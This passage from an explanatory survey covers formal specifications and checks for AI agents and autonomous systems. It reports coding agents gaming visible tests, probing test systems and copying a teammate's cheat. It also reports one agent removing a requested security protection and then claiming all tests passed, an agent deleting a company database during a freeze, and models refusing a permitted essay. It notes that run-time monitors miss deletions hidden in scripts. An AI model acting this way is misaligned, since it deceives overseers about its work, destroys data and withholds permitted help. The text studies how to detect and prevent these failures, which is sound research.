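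Developers' statements about what they will accept may matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round. In another result, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even though it was labelled "rejected", which doesn't fit the argument that the acceptance message made the tests the specification.

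### Proving that the tests contradict the task

Sometimes the tests are wrong, and an agent can't both do what the task says and pass. In one such case, an agent removed a protection against stolen login sessions that the task had explicitly asked it to keep, and then reported that all tests passed. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to detect these conflicts before an agent starts work. Their system uses a language model in three separate roles:

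1. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent writes a connector that feeds each test's input to the Lean program and compares the output with the result the test demands.
4. Lean checks by computation whether at least one test fails.

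If one does, Lean has proved that every program that behaves as specified fails that test:

there is no program f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

The first agent must not see the tests, since it might otherwise copy their error into the specification.

In one task, on Django's year format, the researchers changed the expected output for year 1 from 0001 to 001. The generated specification pads the year with zeros to four digits, so it returns 0001, and Lean confirms that this differs from the test's new expected output.

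Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in this way for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Across six runs with four models, SpecGuard detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts (62 per cent). About half of all attempts produced a Lean proof. In the other detected cases, there was no complete proof, but running the Lean program showed the disagreement.

For comparison, the model GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the tasks directly, by a majority of five votes:

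| GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks: conflict reported | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered tasks: "no conflict" | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered tasks: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original tasks: conflict reported | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's miss rate was much lower because it answered "inconclusive" where the judge answered "no conflict". A developer who also stops all inconclusive tasks would catch about 92 per cent of the altered tasks but hold up about 24 per cent of the original ones. SpecGuard's other advantage is that anyone can recheck its proofs without trusting the model that wrote them.

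Some intentions were much harder to formalise than others:

| What the specification must represent | Tasks | Proved | Inconclusive | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changing states | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Explicit inputs only | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Behaviour of the surrounding framework | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Behaviour outside the available model | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
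| Particular stored data | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A heavy algorithm | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

The main difficulty with algorithms is the effort of writing them in Lean. When SpecGuard can't write the whole algorithm, it usually reports that it has no answer. Stored data are riskier, because an incorrect reconstruction can produce a confident but wrong verdict.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description doesn't determine the behaviour that the altered test checks. For example, one issue was about stacking matrices with no rows or columns, but the altered test checked matrix multiplication. SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive" for that task. Across all 51 tasks, however, it produced proofs in 32 per cent of runs, which suggests that the first agent often assumed the missing behaviour, perhaps based on the code.

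A proof applies only to the Lean versions of the task and the tests. One of the researchers audited 60 proofs and found that 52 relied on faithful translations, 2 on weak ones and 6 on spurious ones. In one case, the connector always reported a failure, regardless of what the test required. The verdict still counted as correct because every altered task contained a conflict. Of the 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69 per cent came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

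On 22 real test conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard reported nine, eight of them with proofs. It was inconclusive on twelve and missed one.

### Rules on what an agent may do

SpecGuard examines the task before the agent starts. A run-time rule instead checks each action while the agent works, like the shields that override a car's controller. Biyani and Dvijotham cite AgentSpec, a 2025 system of this kind, and an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's database during a code freeze. A rule against this needs a trigger (the agent is about to delete data), a condition (a freeze is in force) and a response (block the action and ask a person). In temporal logic:

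G ( freeze ⇒ ¬delete )

A temporal rule can also refer to earlier steps, as in "never delete a table unless the user has approved it since the last backup". The monitor then has to record approvals and backups.

Such a rule holds for every action that passes through the monitor, regardless of the model's training data or prompt. It doesn't cover actions the monitor fails to recognise, such as a deletion hidden in a script that the agent writes and runs. The computer must also be able to look up the rule's condition. For example, a rule could have protected the file in the shared cache only if the system had recorded which files other teams were using. Like the braking rule, which can't make a car reach its destination, this kind of rule can't make an agent finish its work.

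Instructions in a prompt are weaker than enforced restrictions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Blocking internet access would have stopped the searches, but stopping the probing would have required a separate rule.

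### Bounds on answers to a family of prompts

Developers can also bound how often a model gives a bad answer. Because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, developers must first define a family of prompts and assign each one a probability. Suppose a template generates questions about how much of a common painkiller a child may take. With 100 weights, 100 ages and 300 wordings, it produces three million prompts. A program draws prompts at random and compares the dose in each answer with the printed maximum. As with the pedestrian detector, 2,995 independent draws without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

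The bound applies only to this template, this version of the model and these settings. If a parent adds that the child has already taken another medicine, the prompt is outside the family. The bound is also an average, so a rate just under 0.1 per cent could mean that almost 3,000 of the three million prompts produce an excessive dose every time. Someone who wants a dangerous answer needs to find only one such prompt. A run-time rule that blocks any dose above the maximum would cover all prompts if it can reliably find the dose in the text.

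### Specifications in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies' models should behave. They cover much more than a test or a run-time rule, since they are meant to guide the model in any conversation. Language models help turn such documents into training signals by judging answers against the principles.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions and gaps in the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Five OpenAI models answered them, and three models from different companies judged whether the answers complied with the Model Spec.

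All five models' answers failed in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take shared failures as a sign that the document itself is at fault. In one scenario, a user asked for information that had both risks and legitimate research uses. Providing it violated the safety principles, but refusing violated the instruction to "assume best intentions".

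But all five models can also fail when the rule is clear. They all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The rates also can't be applied to ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a trade-off.

Other clauses don't specify which acceptable response is better. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused. Some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges passed every answer, so the document provides no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

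Pairs of judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. The judges flagged about 40 per cent of answers on average, and two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree on 52 per cent. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan risk, and the model gave a simplified example. One judge found that the answer complied, but another classed it as financial advice without the required disclaimer.

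Formalising that clause is easy:

G ( financial advice ⇒ disclaimer )

The formula specifies exactly when the model must add a disclaimer, but the judges disagreed about whether the answer was financial advice. Someone would have to define "financial advice" or let a model classify each answer, which would make the verdict only as reliable as that model.

Formal clauses would make contradictions easier to find. If one clause requires the model to help whenever a legitimate purpose is plausible, and another forbids help whenever serious harm is possible, a solver can show that no answer satisfies both clauses when both conditions hold. Whoever wrote the clauses would then have to rank them, as in a rulebook, or add an exception. Otherwise, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, annotators and training algorithms determine how the conflict is resolved.

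Formalising a requirement makes it less flexible. A formula covers only the conditions its writers defined, whereas a reader can apply "assume best intentions" to a request the writers never imagined. Companies could therefore formalise the clauses with checkable terms, such as a maximum dose or a ban on deleting data during a freeze, and keep the rest in ordinary language. The clauses about intentions, objectivity and harm, which caused much of the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study, would mostly stay informal.

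## How can one check that a specification says what was meant?

A verifier checks a system only against the formula it is given. If that formula does not express what the engineer meant, the proof can be correct and still useless. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Little Tricky Logic* that the tools do not protect users who misunderstand what they have written.

If an engineer tests the braking rule, G [ car moving ⇒ dist > 5 ], on a simulated car with a broken accelerator, the car never moves, so the rule holds in every run. These passes provide no information about the brakes or the network.

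The measurement can also be wrong. The formula looks the same whether *dist* starts at the camera or at the front bumper. If it starts at the camera, and the camera sits 2 metres behind the bumper, a car that stops with its camera 5.2 metres from a pedestrian satisfies the rule, although its bumper is only 3.2 metres away.

A third fault concerns time. The engineer wants the car to brake within two seconds of a pedestrian stepping into the road, but writes "eventually":

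- written: G ( pedestrian ⇒ F braking )
- meant: G ( pedestrian ⇒ F[0,2] braking )

A car that brakes after five seconds satisfies the written formula. At 14 metres per second, it has travelled 70 metres by then.

### Vacuity tests

A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula has no effect on the verdict. *LASA* (2025), on the security of computer chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant" in a system where nobody sends requests.

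When a rule of the form "if P then Q" passes vacuously, the usual cause is that P never happens. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple test in which a program replaces the rule with the statement that P never happens, here G ¬(car moving), and evaluates it on the same run. If that statement is true, the original rule passed vacuously.

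The test exposes the broken accelerator but not the misplaced camera or the missing deadline. It also passes a car that circles an empty car park, because the car is moving, although the run doesn't test the brakes. A vacuous pass isn't always a fault. A rule about what to do when a sensor fails should hold vacuously as long as the sensor works. Researchers have also disagreed about how to define vacuity in general. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) objects that under one common definition, the verdict on the same formula can change when the logic gains new operators.

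### Breaking the system or the formula on purpose

In a mutation test, an engineer deliberately introduces a fault and checks whether the verdict changes. If the reaction rule still holds after the engineer delays the brakes by five seconds, the rule lacks a deadline. A mutation test can also reveal that distance is measured from the camera instead of the bumper, but only if the altered car stops with its bumper between 3 and 5 metres from the pedestrian. That stop should violate the rule, but the rule still holds because the camera is more than 5 metres away. A car that stops closer violates the rule whether distance is measured from the camera or the bumper, so it doesn't reveal the error.

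Engineers can check a formula by altering it, for example by changing F to F[0,2], and looking for a recorded run on which the two versions disagree.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses sensitivity to mutations as one of several signs that a language model has correctly formalised the requirements for a dialysis machine. According to the paper, a formalisation can pass some of these checks and still miss subtle parts of the meaning. Someone also has to decide which altered systems should fail, and that decision depends on the same intention the formula was supposed to capture.

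### Finding and repairing contradictions

A solver can detect a logical contradiction by checking whether any trace satisfies all the requirements. The system that compares software tests with a task description looks for this kind of conflict. Other conflicts arise only in certain situations. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car that must make way for an ambulance, never cross the centre line, and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles. In a narrow street, the car may be unable to do all three. A controller that treats every rule as compulsory then finds no solution, and the car typically stops and blocks the ambulance.

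Their method divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. For each negotiable rule, a program may lower the required satisfaction degree from 0 to −δ, and it looks for the plan with the smallest sum of these relaxations. Suppose the space between the centre line and the clearance zone around a parked van is 0.6 metres too narrow for the car. The car can cross the line by 0.6 metres, pass 0.6 metres too close to the van, or do 0.3 metres of each. All three plans have the same sum, so the program compares their consequences, such as the probability and severity of a collision. It discards a plan if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If several plans remain, someone has to choose between them.

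The sum, like the satisfaction degree, depends on the choice of units. The method also finds a plan without correcting the rules. If the same conflict occurs with every ambulance, the lane rule probably needs an exception.

Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that the requirements are right. A parked car with its brakes on satisfies the braking rule and both versions of the reaction rule, so a solver reports no conflict among them.

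### Example traces

A program can also generate traces for a person to judge. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggest using the satisfaction degree to find traces that barely satisfy a formula, since these are likely to include cases its writer overlooked. For the braking rule, the search would find a trace in which the car's camera is just over 5 metres from a pedestrian. A scale drawing would show the engineer that the bumper is only 3 metres away.

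| Check | Car never moves | Distance measured from camera | No deadline for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity test | finds it | misses it | misses it |
| Altered system | finds it, as even disabled brakes change nothing | finds it if the bumper stops 3 to 5 metres away | finds it if braking starts after two seconds |
| Test for contradictions | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Traces for a person to judge | finds it if they include the system's own runs | finds it if the drawing shows the bumper | finds it if a trace shows late braking |

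These entries come from reasoning about one small example, not from an experiment. The last row also assumes that the person notices the fault.

### How well do people understand formulas?

Experiments suggest that people often miss such faults. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults 30 problems each, based on a game of capture the flag. Each problem showed a starting position and an STL specification for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether all plans that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

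Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they wrongly approved it more often than not. This error is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

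Hurley and colleagues tested whether making examples helps people judge specifications. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications each, and some had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification before answering. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
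| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. They may have found a winning plan and stopped looking for a losing one. The experiment did not test traces that a program chose to expose edge cases, so the case for using such traces is still based on argument rather than experiment.

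Writing formulas is harder than reading them. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate short statements between English and LTL:

| Group | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (G). Without it, the braking rule applies only to the first moment of the trip.

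The paper itself contains a slip of this kind, stating that the formula G(Red) U (not Red) can never be true. The formula is satisfied whenever the red light is off at the start, because an "until" holds immediately if its right-hand side is already true.

Experts also find it much easier to judge a single trace than to write a formula. A follow-up study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed 24 people through a research symposium on temporal logic. About 34 per cent of the formulas they wrote were wrong, compared with 8 per cent of their judgements about whether a trace satisfied a formula. The gap arises partly because people can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. The result still supports asking people about traces, if a program picks the right ones.

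*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People without training in logic used a guided interface to write temporal queries, and they understood the results. But they were asked to describe an agent's behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every accident.

### Translating ordinary language into logic

Language models can write the formulas instead. Most translators generate a formula symbol by symbol. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a small classifier that answers fixed questions. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it determines that the instruction contains a place to visit and a place to avoid, and picks the two places. A fixed program then assembles the formula:

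F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

For nested sentences, another version builds the formula from the outermost operator inwards. The output always has valid syntax.

Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct if exactly the same traces satisfy it and a reference formula. In November 2026 they reported these scores:

| Translator | Robot instructions | Formula shapes absent from training data | Mine rover commands |
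|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The two large models received instructions and examples but no special training for the task. Even at 97.2 per cent accuracy, about one command in 36 gets a formula with the wrong meaning. A language model had paraphrased the rover commands, and real operators may phrase theirs less clearly.

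Automatic checks catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some traces satisfy it and others don't. Of its system's outputs, 86 per cent passed but only 28 per cent matched the reference, so at least 58 per cent passed with a different meaning. For example, "eventually brake" passes both checks whatever the original sentence was. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the errors in its failed translations. Only two were syntax errors, while 32 were omissions of part of the requirement and 23 could make the formula true when the requirement was violated.

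Sometimes the sentence itself has several meanings. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A":

- avoid A only when going to C: F[0,10] B ∨ ( F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A )
- avoid A in either case: F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Their program keeps several grammatical analyses of the sentence, turns each into a formula, merges the duplicates and ranks the rest. They propose showing the user a trajectory for each formula. Here, asking whether a route to B through A is acceptable would show which formula the user meant, because only the first allows it. They demonstrated the translation on sample sentences but did not test whether users choose the right formula.

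Agreement with a reference formula is a weak test, partly because requirements can be ambiguous. The reference records one person's reading, which may differ from the user's. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) shows this in datasets for a logic without time, where defensible alternatives count as errors because there is only one reference. References can also be wrong. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 18 sentence-formula pairs (5.7 per cent) from four datasets, including some with incorrect or trivial formulas. It then removed another 60 pairs to avoid ambiguous timing, or 31 per cent of the two datasets affected.

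A translated formula can match the reference even when its symbols are wrongly defined. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most research on translation uses ready-made symbols and doesn't deal with units or thresholds. If a benchmark supplies the symbol *too_close*, a translator can score 100 per cent even if the car measures the distance from the wrong point, such as its camera.

### Are quantitative specifications easier to check?

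A satisfaction degree makes a Boolean formula easier to test because a program can use it to search for traces that barely pass. But a high degree can hide a vacuous pass. For example, the robot arm scored highest when it never touched the bowl.

Specifications that weigh objectives against each other are harder to check. Some option always has the best total, so a wrong weight never produces a contradiction. Suppose a designer wants a penalty of one point per second of delay and 1,000 points for violating the distance rule, but types 100 instead of 1,000. Training runs normally, and the car learns to violate the rule whenever this saves more than 100 seconds. A wrong scale is just as hard to notice. If the designer enters the intended weights but the program records delay in minutes, the car will wait up to 1,000 minutes to avoid one violation.

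A wrong threshold in a Boolean formula causes no contradiction either, as with the misplaced camera, but checking one trace on each side of the limit is enough to expose it. To check a weight, a person has to compare outcomes. If the designer would wait 200 seconds to avoid a violation but not 2,000, the penalty must lie between 200 and 2,000 points, which rules out 100. With more objectives, the designer has to make more comparisons and may make them inconsistently.

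The evidence that wrong weights go unnoticed is indirect. Of the nine published reward functions for driving that Knox and colleagues could test, seven gave a higher reward to a car that crashes halfway than to one that stays parked. A single comparison revealed the problem, but apparently nobody had made it before publication. Only argument still supports the claim that weights are harder to check than formulas, because the experiments on human understanding tested only Boolean judgements.
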